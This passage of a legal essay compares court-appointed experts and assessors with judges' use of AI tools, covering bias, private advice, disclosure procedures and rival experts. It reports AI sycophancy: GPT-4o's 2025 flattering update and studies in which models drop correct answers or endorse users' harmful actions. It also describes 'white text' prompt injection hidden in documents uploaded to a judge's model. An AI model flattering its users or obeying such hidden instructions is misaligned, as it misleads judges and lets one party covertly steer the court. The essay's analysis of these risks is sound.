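Leaving out the psychologists lowers the Bavarian figure to 20%, still more than twice the Austrian one. Austria's certification law may partly explain the gap, but the surveys cannot separate its effect from other differences between the countries. The Bavarian survey also went out during a public controversy over the role of expert reports in the Gustl Mollath case, one of several alleged miscarriages of justice that prompted the study. The controversy may have affected who replied and what they remembered. Jordan found his experts through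 internet searches because there was no public register. Of those who received the questionnaire, 46% responded, but the rate was only 29% among psychologists, who reported the most hints.

In Bavaria, 41% of the experts who had received a hint earned more than half their income from reports, compared with 23% of all the experts surveyed. Austria showed a similar pattern. Experts who live off reports also write more of them and so have had more chances to receive at least one hint, which could explain the pattern even if courts do not target the experts who depend on them most. Neither survey asked whether the experts had followed the hints, so the figures show how many experts had received them but not how many reports changed as a result.

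A few Austrian experts described the incentive in handwritten comments. One wrote that experts get more commissions when their reports suit the authorities, and another wrote that judges appoint only their favorites. A third suggested choosing experts at random so that the judge in the case would have no say in the appointment.

Random selection would weaken the incentive while still letting experts gain experience. Several Austrian experts objected to limiting the number of reports each expert may write because a limit would keep them from gaining that experience. In Bavaria, psychiatrists did the most court work and were the least likely to support a limit, at 4%. They may have been protecting their income or the quality of their work. The German government later proposed that judges hear the parties before choosing an expert. A legal scholar noted in a statement to the Bundestag, the German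 parliament, that the bill responded to public doubts about experts' neutrality. Such a hearing could reveal that a judge always appoints the same person, but not a hint given to the expert afterwards.

### Immersion in a long case

Some cases last so long that the advisor becomes part of the dispute. In *Cobell*, Native Americans sued the US Department of the Interior for mishandling money it held in trust for them. *In re Brooks* (Ginsburg 2004), a decision of the federal appeals court in Washington, describes what happened to the two advisors appointed by the trial judge, Royce Lamberth.

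In 1999, with the consent of both sides, Judge Lamberth appointed Alan Balaran as special master to oversee the exchange of evidence. The judge later authorized Balaran to visit the places where the Interior Department kept trust records. In 2001, again with consent, he appointed Joseph Kieffer as court monitor for a year, to report on the department's reforms. Kieffer could talk privately with anyone he needed to. Within six months he had written four reports, all unflattering to the department, and they led the judge to begin contempt proceedings against the Secretary of the Interior. When Kieffer's year was up, the judge renewed the appointment over the department's objection. The appeals court removed Kieffer in 2003 because the department had not consented.

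Balaran's invoices recorded private contacts with the plaintiffs' lawyers, with unnamed employees of the department and with informants he called "moles", including one listed as "Mole 43". In January 2001 he wrote to a Justice Department lawyer, Phillip Brooks, accusing government lawyers of a campaign to undermine him. He said he had been "called worse things by better lawyers" but would not accept attempts to stop employees from talking to him.

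In September 2002 Judge Lamberth asked Balaran to investigate whether 37 people, including Brooks, should face contempt proceedings. Balaran was then gathering evidence about people he had already quarreled with. Judge Lamberth argued that this was acceptable because he would review the findings afresh. The appeals court disagreed, because a biased investigator can influence the result by choosing what to put in the file. It compared the arrangement to a judge sending a law clerk to a crime scene to take fingerprints and interview witnesses. Balaran had resigned by then, but the court barred anyone from using the contempt reports he had written.

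The appeals court treated Judge Lamberth differently. Kieffer's time sheets showed more than 80 private meetings with him, totalling over 120 hours. The judge said they had discussed Kieffer's activities as monitor and not his findings, and the appeals court accepted this. In an Illinois mental health case, by contrast, the judge had refused to describe his private meetings with a panel of experts.

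*Cobell* is a single, unusually bitter case. The appeals court found that a reasonable observer would doubt Balaran's impartiality, but it did not find that his conclusions were wrong. The department had mishandled the money, so a neutral person might also have grown impatient with it. Still, the case shows why consent at the start gives limited protection. The department accepted both men before it knew how they would behave, and it took an appeals court to remove the monitor.

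### Safeguards for prison cases

Congress had already addressed some of these problems in the Prison Litigation Reform Act of 1996, which applies to special masters in federal lawsuits over prison conditions. These lawsuits can also keep a court supervising an institution for years.

The Act takes much of the choice away from the judge. The prison authorities and the prisoners each propose up to five names, and each side can strike up to three from the other's list. The judge must choose from those who remain. A party that thinks the chosen master is partial can appeal without waiting for the case to end.

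The court pays the master from the judiciary's own budget, at an hourly rate capped at the rate for lawyers whom courts appoint to defend poor people. Neither side therefore pays the master, and the fee does not depend on who wins. But the cap may deter well-qualified people who can earn more elsewhere.

The judge must review every six months whether the case still needs a master. The appointment ends when the court's supervision of the prison ends. The master must make findings on the record and may not make findings or communicate ex parte, meaning without the parties.

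In *Cobell*, these rules would have prevented the private sources and the private meetings. They would have done less about Balaran's growing hostility, because the parties strike candidates before the work starts. The six-monthly review covers whether the court still needs a master, not whether the master is still neutral, and the judge who conducts it has come to rely on the master. A master who wants to keep the job also has some reason to keep finding problems, since the job ends when the court is satisfied. Congress dealt thoroughly with selection and pay, but relied mainly on a ban on private contact to prevent drift.

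### Who pays for an AI advisor

A court that buys an AI tool avoids the payment problems of Rule 706. Los Angeles pays for Learned Hand under a contract whose price does not depend on who wins. Neither side has to pay for advice that harms it, and a litigant's poverty does not affect the vendor's chances of being paid. Congress chose a similar payment arrangement for prison cases.

But a vendor that sells legal research tools to courts may also sell them to law firms, companies and government agencies that appear in those courts. If one of them pays the vendor far more than the court does, the vendor is not independent of the parties just because public money pays for the court's subscription. The national breast implant panel asked its candidates about consulting income for the same reason. A court could ask a vendor for a list of its largest customers.

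The vendor depends on contract renewal much as a Bavarian psychologist may depend on court reports for income. Riverside's trial of the tool is worth little to the vendor except for the larger contract that might follow. The judges and staff attorneys who use the tool will strongly influence whether the vendor gets that contract. They can tell immediately whether a memo is clear and whether it supports the result they expected, but learning that it was wrong takes much longer, and they may never find out if nobody appeals. If the vendor uses their ratings to improve the tool, it could therefore end up rewarding the tool for agreeing with them.

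OpenAI had this problem with ChatGPT in April 2025, when it released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users and endorsed their doubtful ideas. It began withdrawing the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that OpenAI had begun to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the training signal that limited flattery. The results of its usual pre-release tests had looked good, and users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

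### Sycophancy

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear, is the closest thing in AI to a special master's drift towards one side. But the model usually drifts towards the person asking, who in a court is the judge or a member of the judge's staff.

Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025), in *SycEval*, measured sycophancy by asking three models questions in mathematics and medicine and then disputing their answers. The models changed their answers to match the user in 58% of cases. Most of these changes corrected a wrong answer, but in about 15% of all cases the model replaced a correct answer with an incorrect one. Objections that included a citation were the most likely to cause this, which is worrying for legal work, where almost every argument includes citations. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may resist better.

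People also tend to like sycophantic advice. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that eleven models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or harming someone. In experiments with about 1,600 participants, those who received sycophantic answers rated them as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. The study covered personal conflicts, not legal questions, and judges are trained to hear both sides. But if court staff had the same preference, a court would be more likely to renew its contract for a sycophantic tool.

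A judge can unintentionally hint to a model which outcome they want. The Bavarian survey asked experts whether they had ever received such a hint. A judge who asks a tool to draft a ruling denying a motion gives it a much clearer signal than most of those experts probably received. This is harmless if the judge has already decided and only needs a draft, but it matters if the judge then takes the fluent draft as confirmation that denying the motion was right. The judge would reduce this risk by asking for the strongest case on each side before stating a view.

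A court can test for sycophancy much as it would test whether a model favors its developer. It could submit the same case file many times, changing only whether the request says the judge is inclined to grant the motion, inclined to deny it or undecided. If the model's assessment of the law shifts with the judge's inclination, the size of the shift measures the sycophancy. The court could also change the request to say that it comes from a prosecutor or a defense lawyer, to see whether the model sides with whoever is asking.

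In the human experiments, Murrie and colleagues found less bias on the more standardized instrument, so asking a model a narrow question, such as whether a filing met a deadline, may be safer than asking for an overall view of the case. But the table of competing explanations did not help the German participants, so telling a model to consider both sides may not solve the problem. A court would need to compare the results with and without that instruction.

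Courts can also counter immersion by starting each case with a model that has no memory of earlier ones, which they can't do with a person. Balaran, for example, could not forget his quarrel with the government's lawyers when he began the contempt investigation. A tool that stores a judge's past drafts and corrections to imitate the judge's style loses some of this advantage, because the same files also record how the judge usually rules.

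## Private advice and disclosure to the parties

A party can answer bad advice only if it knows what the advisor told the judge. For more than a century, judges in English and Canadian shipping cases took technical advice in private, and the parties saw only the judgment. Courts in both countries ended the practice between 1997 and 2005. England replaced it with a five-step procedure that a judge consulting a chatbot could also follow.

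### How secret advice to Admiralty judges ended

In collision cases at the Admiralty Court in London, the assessors come from Trinity House, a corporation of mariners. In *The Hannibal*, an 1867 case, Sir Robert Phillimore announced that he would no longer sum up the evidence for the assessors. Instead, he would retire with them and give judgment when they returned. After that, the parties did not hear how the judge put the case to the assessors or what they replied.

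A second rule made the secrecy worse by normally barring the parties from calling their own experts on seamanship when assessors sat. Judges thought such experts would make the assessors redundant. A party could therefore lose because of a technical opinion it had never seen and could not offer evidence against.

Canadian courts inherited both rules. In *Porto Seguro v. Belcan S.A.* (1997), the insurer failed to show that the assessors were biased but won on its complaint about secrecy. The trial judge had refused to hear its three expert witnesses and had not revealed what she asked the two assessors or what they answered. She then noted that the plaintiffs had offered nothing to contradict the defense's account of how the ship carrying the cargo had been moving before the collision, although this was because she had followed the rule against expert witnesses. The Supreme Court of Canada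 ordered a new trial, thirteen years after the collision.

Justice Beverley McLachlin, writing for the court, said that assessors may help a judge understand technical evidence the parties have presented, and that the judge might not have to disclose those conversations. But if assessors advise on a fact the parties dispute, the judge must disclose the advice and let the parties respond. Otherwise, she wrote, people might also think the assessor was deciding the case.

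She also doubted that any assessor could know everything a modern collision case involves. She quoted Justice Collier, a Canadian judge who had sat with very able assessors who had never used a ship's course recorder. In 1975 Collier tried a more open method. He invited the lawyers to draft questions for the assessors before closing arguments, and planned to print the questions and answers in his judgment. Neither side suggested a question and he had none himself, so he never took formal advice from his two assessors, both captains.

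The English rule changed in 2004 with the Court of Appeal's decision in *The "Bow Spring" and the "Manzanillo II"* (reported in 2005). A tanker in the Suez Canal had deliberately run aground to avoid a dredger that seemed about to enter the channel. The court held that the practice begun in *The Hannibal* violated the right to a fair hearing under the European Convention on Human Rights, which includes the chance to know and comment on the evidence. Judges must therefore show the assessors' advice to the parties' lawyers and let them comment on it. The court added that if the lawyers had seen the advice, they might have cleared up a point central to the dispute.

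### The five steps in *Global Mariner*

Gross (2005), in *Global Mariner (Owners) v Atlantic Crusader (Owners)*, turned that principle into a procedure. The *Global Mariner* had sunk within minutes of hitting an anchored ship on the Orinoco River in Venezuela. Mr Justice Gross agreed the procedure with the judge in charge of the Admiralty Court, who wanted it used in all collision cases. It works as follows:

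1. By the time of closing arguments at the latest, the judge discusses with the lawyers the topics on which the assessors might advise.
2. The judge's questions normally stay within those topics. If they go further, the next two steps protect the parties.
3. The judge shows the lawyers the final questions and the assessors' answers before handing down any draft judgment.
4. The lawyers can then argue, normally in writing, about whether the judge should follow the advice. They can apply for an oral hearing if they have a good reason.
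5. The judge and the assessors consider those arguments, and the exchange normally ends there. If the judge asks further questions, the judgment records them with the answers and the judge's reasons for accepting or rejecting the advice. The lawyers need not see them first.

The last step is needed because the fourth could otherwise repeat indefinitely. A party that dislikes an answer will criticize it, the criticism may lead the judge to ask a new question, and the parties can then criticize the new answer. Gross wanted to avoid the cost and delay of this "ping pong" after the hearing, so he guaranteed the parties one chance to comment and left any further round to the judge's discretion.

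A follow-up question is likely to concern the point the parties are fighting over, but they may first see the answer in the judgment. By then they can only appeal, although the appeals court can at least see from the judgment what the assessors said. The Academy of Experts, a professional body, praised the procedure in *Guidelines for Assessors*, its note on the case, for curbing judges' temptation to ask an assessor privately about whatever occurs to them, though the fifth step still allows a little of this. The Court of Appeal nevertheless cited Gross's guidance in 2006, in a dispute between the oilfield companies Halliburton and Smith International that did not involve a collision.

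Nigel Teare, one of the barristers in *Global Mariner*, later became a judge and used the procedure himself. In a case about a collision outside the port of Jebel Ali, in the United Arab Emirates, he first put 80% of the blame on a container ship, the *Ever Smart*, and 20% on a tanker, the *Alexandra 1*. The UK Supreme Court then ruled that the tanker had a duty to keep out of the container ship's way, and Teare had to divide the blame again (Teare, 2022). He needed his two assessors to tell him when the tanker should have turned.

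He sent his draft questions to the lawyers. At the request of the tanker's side, he added one about whether a turn four or five minutes before the collision would have been enough. The assessors said it would not, and that the tanker should have turned 18 minutes before. The tanker's lawyers objected that this advice rested on mistaken assumptions, including that the navigation rules require a ship to act at the earliest possible moment.

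Teare asked the assessors further questions. They replied that the tanker could have waited until 15 minutes before the collision. They said they had considered a range of times but had given the one they thought best because "the question specified a time". They also apologized for missing a finding in his first judgment about the tanker's rudder, but said it did not change their advice.

Disclosure revealed that the assessors' precise answer was one end of a range, and that they had chosen it partly because of how the judge had phrased the question. The tanker's main argument still failed, because the assessors still thought a turn at four or five minutes was far too late. Teare also let both sides comment on the second set of answers, which the fifth step allows but does not require. The two rounds of written comments ran from December 8 to January 20.

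### The judge removed after a private briefing

American courts have dealt with private advice partly through the rules on when a judge must leave a case. The leading example is *In the Matter of James R. Edgar* (1996), from the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois. Plaintiffs had claimed that the state's mental health care system violated the US Constitution. With both sides' consent, the trial judge appointed three experts to investigate the system. They could meet patients and staff without lawyers present, because they could not otherwise have collected reliable information.

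The panel then began to meet the judge privately as well. He described the meetings as administrative and "social". About two years after one meeting, which lasted three and a half hours, the state's lawyers obtained the agenda, which a panel member had written. The experts had used the meeting to preview their conclusions and persuade the judge that their methods were sound. The agenda was also the draft outline of their final report. The state asked the judge to step down and tried to find out what had been said. He refused, blocked its subpoenas and claimed a "judicial privilege".

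The appeals court said that such a privilege usually protects a judge's deliberations, not arrangements for hotels or expenses. By claiming it, the judge had in effect admitted that the meetings were about the case. The court removed him three days after receiving the state's petition, with the trial due to start the following month.

Federal law disqualifies a judge who has "personal knowledge of disputed evidentiary facts". The plaintiffs argued that what a judge learns in chambers, as part of the job, is not personal. The appeals court answered with the reason for the distinction. Information that reaches a judge through a hearing goes into the record, where the parties can see, dispute and test it. The private briefing left nothing in the record, so nobody could establish what the experts had said or how reliable it was. The court compared the briefing to the judge touring a mental institution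 undercover, except that he had sent agents and heard their report in secret.

Under this reasoning, a judge's knowledge is personal if the parties had no chance to test it, even if the judge got it at work from a court-appointed expert. The court noted that other judges had taken the same view of what a judge learns at a workshop on a subject, even when other people could attend. It said that disqualifying a judge for picking up a trivial fact in the middle of a long case could be unjust, but that these discussions had been "calculated, material, and wholly unnecessary".

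The parties had not consented to the private meetings. An early draft of the order appointing the panel included a sentence allowing the panel to talk to the judge without the lawyers, but the final version left it out. Consent would not have prevented the judge's disqualification anyway, because the law does not let parties waive this ground.

The court's second reason was that a reasonable observer would doubt the judge's impartiality. By discussing the panel's methods in private, he seemed to have approved them before the state could challenge them. The experts had also taken sides, and one had written to the judge that the fight "needs to be won on the street, not just in court". The appeals court therefore took away the panel's status as court-appointed experts and left the new judge to decide whether the plaintiffs could call its members as their own witnesses.

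### How common private contact was

Other judges have also talked to their experts alone, though the Illinois judge was unusual in how far he went and in refusing to explain himself. In Cecil and Willging's 1993 study, more than half of the responding judges who had appointed an expert said they had communicated directly with the expert outside the parties' presence. About half of these judges kept to procedural matters such as the expert's availability, while the others took technical advice.

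The parties usually seem to have agreed to the arrangement. Some judges said the parties had expressly consented, and in the remaining cases the interviews suggested that the parties knew about it and either consented or did not object. But Cecil and Willging did not ask every judge about consent, and they had only the judges' accounts.

Judges and experts sometimes discussed the substance of the case in private. One expert sat beside the judge through a long trial and discussed the evidence with him during breaks and at the end of each day, and neither told the parties what they had said. Another expert checked a draft opinion for technical errors. One judge kept a record of the private discussions and gave the parties their exact content. Another judge regretted that his private contact with the expert had been limited. He said he would not use an expert again unless they could talk alone,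 because he needed one-to-one teaching.

Three years later, *Edgar* made some of these arrangements riskier, because the parties' consent could no longer protect a judge who had privately learned disputed facts. It did not rule out private explanations of evidence the parties had already presented, which is the role *Reilly* gives to technical advisors. American law therefore draws nearly the same distinction as McLachlin did in Canada. The distinction is hard to maintain in practice, because an expert who explains how a test works can easily go on to say whether a party's witness carried it out properly. Without a record, nobody else will know that this happened.

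### What a chatbot session most resembles

A judge who asks a chatbot questions also receives advice in private. Whether the parties should see the exchange depends on which older source of advice the chatbot most resembles.

The argument for treating a chatbot like a private expert comes from *Edgar*, because the court's definition of personal knowledge does not require the informant to be human. If a judge asks a chatbot how long a machine part should last, and the parties disagree about that, the answer is as untested as the panel's briefing. But a chatbot session creates an exact transcript, whereas the panel's briefing could not be reconstructed. Keeping the transcript would meet the court's objection about the missing record, but the answer would remain untested until the parties had a chance to respond. A single casual question is also much less extensive than a briefing of three and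 a half hours, so the same concern need not lead to the same remedy.

Judges who see the chatbot as a law clerk have a good reason to keep the session private. They need to try out half-formed ideas, and they might stop if the losing party could search every question for signs of bias. The comparison works well when the chatbot summarizes the filings or lists relevant cases. It does not justify getting new facts from the chatbot, because a clerk may not gather those either, as the appeals court made clear in *Cobell*.

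Even on questions of law, a commercial chatbot may be more like an outsider than a member of the judge's staff. The 1987 code of conduct for federal judges, which Cecil and Willging quote, let a judge consult a disinterested legal expert if the judge told the parties who the expert was and what the advice said, and gave them a reasonable chance to respond. If that rule covers a law professor, it should probably cover a commercial chatbot too.

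The reference book is the most permissive comparison, since judges look up words in dictionaries without asking anyone. Some have started to use chatbots for the same purpose. According to *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026), Judge Newsom used a language model to test the "ordinary meaning" of a term, and supporters of the practice think models could do better than dictionaries. They argue that a judge can choose the dictionary with the most convenient definition, whereas a model may come closer to how most people understand a word.

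But everyone can read the same page of a dictionary, and its editors wrote it without knowing about the case, whereas a chatbot composes a new answer to the judge's own question. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* points out that asking a chatbot for a word's ordinary meaning also assumes that there is a single correct answer. A party that wants to argue that the word is ambiguous can't object to that assumption if it doesn't know that the judge asked.

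Each of the three comparisons fits some questions, so a rule that always put the tool in the same category would work badly. McLachlin's test works better because it depends on what the advisor is asked to do. A judge could privately ask a model to explain a term in an expert's report, but would have to disclose a question about whether the expert was right. The two questions may come within a minute of each other, and a model may give an opinion the judge did not ask for. The judge would therefore need to save the whole session, even if the parties saw only part of it.

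### How wording and repetition change the answer

The *Global Mariner* procedure covers the judge's questions as well as the answers. That matters with human advisors because their answers can depend on the questions, as Teare's case shows. When he asked his assessors for a single time, they gave one. His assessors at the first trial had also said that the tanker did not have to keep a minimum distance from the channel's first buoys, whereas those at the second said it should not have gone too close to the entrance. Teare attributed the tension largely to his questions, because he asked only the second group about the rule that the Supreme Court had applied.

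Language models have the same weakness, and much smaller changes in wording can expose it. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) asked models about the ordinary meaning of legal terms, varying the wording while keeping the literal content as constant as possible, and found that their answers were unstable. An earlier study had also found instability, but it had used another model to paraphrase the questions, and some of those paraphrases changed the substance. The tighter control makes the new result harder to dismiss as different answers to different questions.

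Other researchers are more positive and conclude that, under controlled conditions, models can reliably track a human consensus about what a text means. *Prompting from the bench* replies that even if a model's answers were stable, judges should hesitate to rely on a system that is wrong a fifth of the time and gives no dependable sign of how confident it is.

Models can also change their answer when the wording stays the same. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) collected 500 questions about which side should win a real case, each with the facts and the competing arguments. They put each question to leading models more than once, with the randomness setting at zero. The same model sometimes picked different sides on the same question.

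These models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5, which are now old, and the questions were hard enough that human lawyers might also disagree on them. Newer models may be more consistent. But the result means that showing the parties one question and one answer may not be full disclosure. If a judge asks five times and accurately discloses only the third answer, the parties can't tell how consistent the model was.

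### Running an AI query through the five steps

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* reports that Judge Joshua Deahl of the District of Columbia Court of Appeals, in an animal cruelty case, asked a model whether it is harmful to leave a dog in a parked car for more than an hour when it is 98 degrees outside. He wanted to test claims about what counts as common knowledge. Suppose a trial judge wanted to ask the same question and followed the *Global Mariner* procedure.

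Before closing arguments, the judge would tell both sides that she was thinking of asking a model about the danger of heat in parked cars. The defense might reply that this is a question for a veterinarian, and the prosecution might say that everyone already knows the answer. Either objection could persuade her not to ask. Justice Collier's assessors similarly received no questions after his invitation to the lawyers.

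If she went ahead, the second step would limit her to that topic. She could not then ask whether the defendant's explanation sounded believable without giving the lawyers a chance to respond. Keeping to the topic would take more discipline with a chatbot than with a sea captain, because a follow-up question takes seconds and nobody else is in the room.

At the third step, before drafting her ruling, she would give the lawyers her exact wording, the full answer, the model's name and version, and any documents she had uploaded. She would also have to include every attempt, for the reason Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's results suggest. The Dutch judge who took the lifespan of solar panels from ChatGPT was honest about it, but only in the judgment, when it was too late for either neighbor to correct the figure.

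The lawyers would probably comment first on what the question left out. The defense could point out that the question does not mention whether the windows were open, whether the car was in the shade or what kind of dog it was. It might also object to the word "harmful" if the law requires something more specific. The lawyers could also put the same question to the same model themselves, which no party can do with an assessor. If a version that mentions open windows gets a different answer, they could show that answer to the judge.

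This makes the fifth step more important with AI. Human assessors took weeks to answer Teare's second set of questions, and that delay discouraged a third. With a chatbot, each side could write a hundred versions of the question in an afternoon and submit the ones that helped it. The judge could prevent this by letting each side propose one wording, running each version a fixed number of times and reporting all the answers. She would then record the results in her ruling and explain whether she relied on them. If the answers still depended on small changes in wording, she would have good reason to ignore the model and hear from a veterinarian.

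The whole procedure would be excessive for a request to shorten a summary or find a citation. Gross designed it for advice on disputed questions in collision cases, where the sums at stake can justify some delay. The *Alexandra 1*'s recoverable losses, for example, were about $9.3 million.

### Rules on disclosing a judge's use of AI

England's rules for AI are far less strict than its rules for assessors. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) states that judges are "not generally obliged to describe the research or preparatory work" behind a judgment. It allows judges to use generative AI as a secondary tool if they check its output and read the underlying documents themselves. It advises against using AI for legal analysis or to find new information that they cannot verify.

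In October 2026 the judiciary added a *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which covers how judges use AI and what safeguards apply. According to Scottish Legal News' *England*, the statement allows AI to support the courts' work but not to replace judicial decisions.

Expert witnesses, by contrast, have been told to be open about using AI. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reported in November that a judge had given this instruction, in line with a recommendation from the Civil Justice Council, an advisory body. The American examples in the table below come from the federal judges' code of 1987 and from the two California courts trying out Learned Hand.

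| Who is using what | What the parties should learn |
|---|---|
| English judge, advice from a nautical assessor | The questions and answers, before any draft judgment |
| English judge, AI in research or preparation | Generally nothing |
| English lawyer, AI in preparing a case | Generally nothing if the use is responsible, though it depends on the context |
| Expert witness in the UK, AI in preparing evidence | That the expert used it, under the judge's 2026 instruction |
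| US federal judge, advice from an outside legal expert (1987 code) | Who the expert is and the substance of the advice, with a chance to respond |
| Los Angeles or Riverside judge, generative AI | That the judge used it, but only if it wrote the entire document |

Experts should arguably have to disclose more than judges, provided that a judge's preparation adds no facts of its own. An expert's report is evidence, and the other side needs to know before cross-examination how the expert produced it. A judge's preparation is not evidence, and the judge must give reasons that the parties can challenge on appeal. If a judge asks a chatbot the question that an assessor would have answered, however, the reasoning in *The Bow Spring* applies just as well. The word "generally" in the guidance leaves room for that exception, but English judges would be better served if the guidance stated it.

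The California rule bases disclosure on how much of a document the AI wrote, which has little to do with fairness to the parties. A judge who wrote every word of a ruling could take its decisive fact from a chatbot without having to disclose anything, but might have to disclose that a tool had written an entire routine scheduling order.

Some of the English advice on confidentiality would also make disclosure harder. The judiciary tells judges to turn off chat history in public chatbots where they can, so that the company does not train on their questions and deletes the conversations after 30 days. This protects private information but removes the record that would distinguish a chatbot session from the unrecorded meeting in Illinois. A judge could follow the advice and still save a copy of the conversation in the case file.

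The same guidance warns that a party can put "white text" in a document, meaning instructions colored so that people cannot see them but a model can read them. If the judge uploads the document, the party has communicated with the judge's advisor without the judge or the other side knowing, a kind of private contact that no assessor had to deal with. Disclosing the model's answer might not reveal the hidden instructions, so the other side would also need the electronic file that the judge gave to the model.

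## Testing the advice: questioning, replies and rival experts

A party that has seen an advisor's conclusions can challenge them by questioning the advisor, asking for the data, replying in writing or calling its own expert. Rule 706 gives every party the right to learn a court-appointed expert's findings, to take a deposition (questioning under oath before trial) and to cross-examine the expert at trial. Technical advisors are subject to none of this because they give no evidence.

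### How hard parties question a neutral expert

Parties usually cross-examined the court-appointed experts who testified in the cases Cecil and Willging studied, but apparently without much effect. About half of the experts testified. Of the twenty judges who described such testimony, fifteen said that one or both parties had cross-examined the expert. None suggested that the questions had troubled the expert, and Cecil and Willging saw no sign of rigorous questioning. Depositions took place in only about one case in four.

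The interviewers asked whether cross-examination had happened, but not how well it went, and the judges were describing experts they had appointed themselves. An expert may also stay calm under questioning because the report is right. Questioning can still expose other problems. In the breast implant litigation, it revealed payments that the screening had missed.

A lawyer who does not know the field may struggle to find the weak point in a technical report, so some judges arranged for specialists to test each other's work. Three judges asked the court's expert for a preliminary report and let the expert revise it after reading the reports of the parties' experts. Another court ordered the parties' experts to answer under oath questions from the court's expert, who could then revise her own report.

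### When a chance to reply comes too late

In *Mantovanelli v. France* (1997), the European Court of Human Rights considered when parties should be able to respond to a court-appointed expert. A young woman had died after a series of operations at a public hospital in Nancy, and her parents, who blamed the anesthetic, sued the hospital. A French administrative court appointed a medical expert to report on whether the staff had been negligent. The expert interviewed hospital employees and consulted medical documents, but the parents could not attend the interviews and had not seen the documents. They received the finished report and could criticize it before the court ruled against them.

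In *Mantovanelli v France*, the European Court of Human Rights held by five votes to four that the parents had not had a fair hearing. The French judges were free to reject the expert's report, but it was "likely to have a preponderant influence" on their view of the facts because it answered the same question they had to decide, in a field they did not know. If the parents had been present when the expert interviewed the hospital's employees, they could have questioned the employees while the expert was still forming an opinion. Instead, they could only dispute the finished report's conclusions, which were drawn from answers they had not heard.

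Three of the four dissenting judges on the European Court of Human Rights thought a later chance to comment was enough. They reasoned that an expert is not a court, and that each party needs a realistic opportunity to comment on everything in the court's file before the final decision. The majority's view better fits how experts work, because facts that an expert never collected are hard to add afterwards. The parents won, but the Court awarded them only their costs and no damages, because it refused to speculate about whether a fair procedure would have changed the result.

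American experts have also collected facts from one side alone. About half of the judges who answered Cecil and Willging's question about this let the expert talk separately to one or more parties. One judge let an expert speak directly to an institution's officers to get the fullest possible account of conditions there. Cecil and Willging thought such contact was more convenient than necessary, and that letting the other side take part might prevent constitutional challenges. They found no such challenge to a court-appointed expert. But in *Ruiz v. Estelle* (1982), a case about Texas prisons, a federal appeals court rejected an order that let a special master report personal observations without a formal hearing.

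The *Global Mariner* procedure partly avoids the problem because the lawyers discuss the topics before the assessors answer. With an AI advisor, a late objection is easier to deal with, because the court can add a missing document to the file and run the model again from the beginning. Nobody could repeat the interviews in Nancy as if the expert had not yet formed an opinion.

### Why a neutral expert may discourage rivals

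A party can also answer the court's expert with one of its own, but it will pay for one only if the evidence might change the judge's mind. Kim and Koh (2018), in *Court-Appointed Experts and Accuracy in Adversarial Litigation*, used a mathematical model of a lawsuit to study how a court-appointed expert affects the parties' incentive to provide expert evidence. In the model, the court's expert gives the judge more information overall and reduces errors. But the parties have less reason to supply expert information themselves, so the judge gains less than the court expert's report alone would suggest.

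*Adversarial Bias and Court-Appointed Experts in Litigation* (Kim and Yoon, 2019) presents a related model in which litigants respond to a court-appointed expert by choosing biased experts of their own more often. The judge still makes fewer mistakes but sees distorted evidence more often. *Centralized vs. Decentralized Institutions for Expert Testimony* (Kim, 2015) found that a judge decides more accurately with a court-appointed expert than with the same amount of advice from the parties' experts. However, litigants will pay for an expert in some cases where the judge would find one too expensive.

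How much the parties cut back should depend on what the court's expert covers. In a 2011 *Harvard Law Review* article, the law professor Matthew Stephenson distinguished information that replaces other information from information that makes it more valuable. If the court's doctor and a party's doctor read the same X-ray, the party's reading is worth less once the judge has the court's. But if the court's expert establishes how much of a chemical reached a town's wells, evidence about how that dose affects people becomes more useful, and a party may be more willing to pay for it. Stephenson thought the first situation was probably more common.

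These models do not measure how real litigants behave. American judges have appointed experts so rarely, and often so late, that few parties could have planned for them. An AI tool that a judge uses in every case is much easier to anticipate. If two neighbors expect the judge to ask a model how long solar panels last, neither may pay an engineer to find out.

### Why two advocates may find more than one neutral expert

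*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) makes the best-known economic argument for rival investigators. It argues that it can be hard to motivate one person to look for evidence on both sides, because evidence for one side cancels evidence for the other. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates the model in a form that is easy to try with numbers.

Suppose a judge must decide whether to raise an award, lower it or leave it unchanged. There is a 50% chance that good evidence exists for raising it and, independently, a 50% chance that good evidence exists for lowering it. Searching for either kind takes an investigator $6,000 worth of effort. If the evidence exists, the search finds it 80% of the time, so each search has a 40% chance of success. The judge changes the award only if evidence turns up on just one side.

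The court cannot check how hard anyone searched, so it pays according to the decision. First, suppose it hires two advocates, one for each side. An advocate wins by finding evidence when the opponent finds none, which happens 24% of the time (0.4 × 0.6). A $25,000 fee for winning therefore pays each advocate $6,000 on average, just enough to cover the effort, and the two cost the court an average of $12,000.

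Now suppose the court hires one neutral investigator and pays the same $25,000 whenever the award changes in either direction. Searching one side costs the investigator $6,000 in effort and gives a 40% chance of the fee, worth $10,000 on average. Searching both sides raises the chance only to 48%, because the findings from the second search often cancel those from the first. The extra 8 percentage points are worth $2,000 but cost another $6,000, so the investigator searches only one side. The fee would have to rise to $75,000 to make the second search worthwhile.

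| | Two advocates | One neutral investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | $25,000 each, if the award changes in that advocate's favor | $75,000, if the award changes either way |
| Chance of earning the fee | 24% each | 48% |
| Cost of the effort | $12,000 in total | $12,000 |
| Average payment by the court | $12,000 in total | $36,000 |

In general, if a search costs *K* and succeeds with probability *x*, an advocate needs a fee of *K*/[*x*(1 − *x*)] and the neutral investigator needs *K*/[*x*(1 − 2*x*)]. The second fee grows without limit as *x* approaches one half, and above that point no fee of this kind will persuade the neutral investigator to search both sides. Paying for an unchanged award would not help, because the investigator could earn that money by doing nothing.

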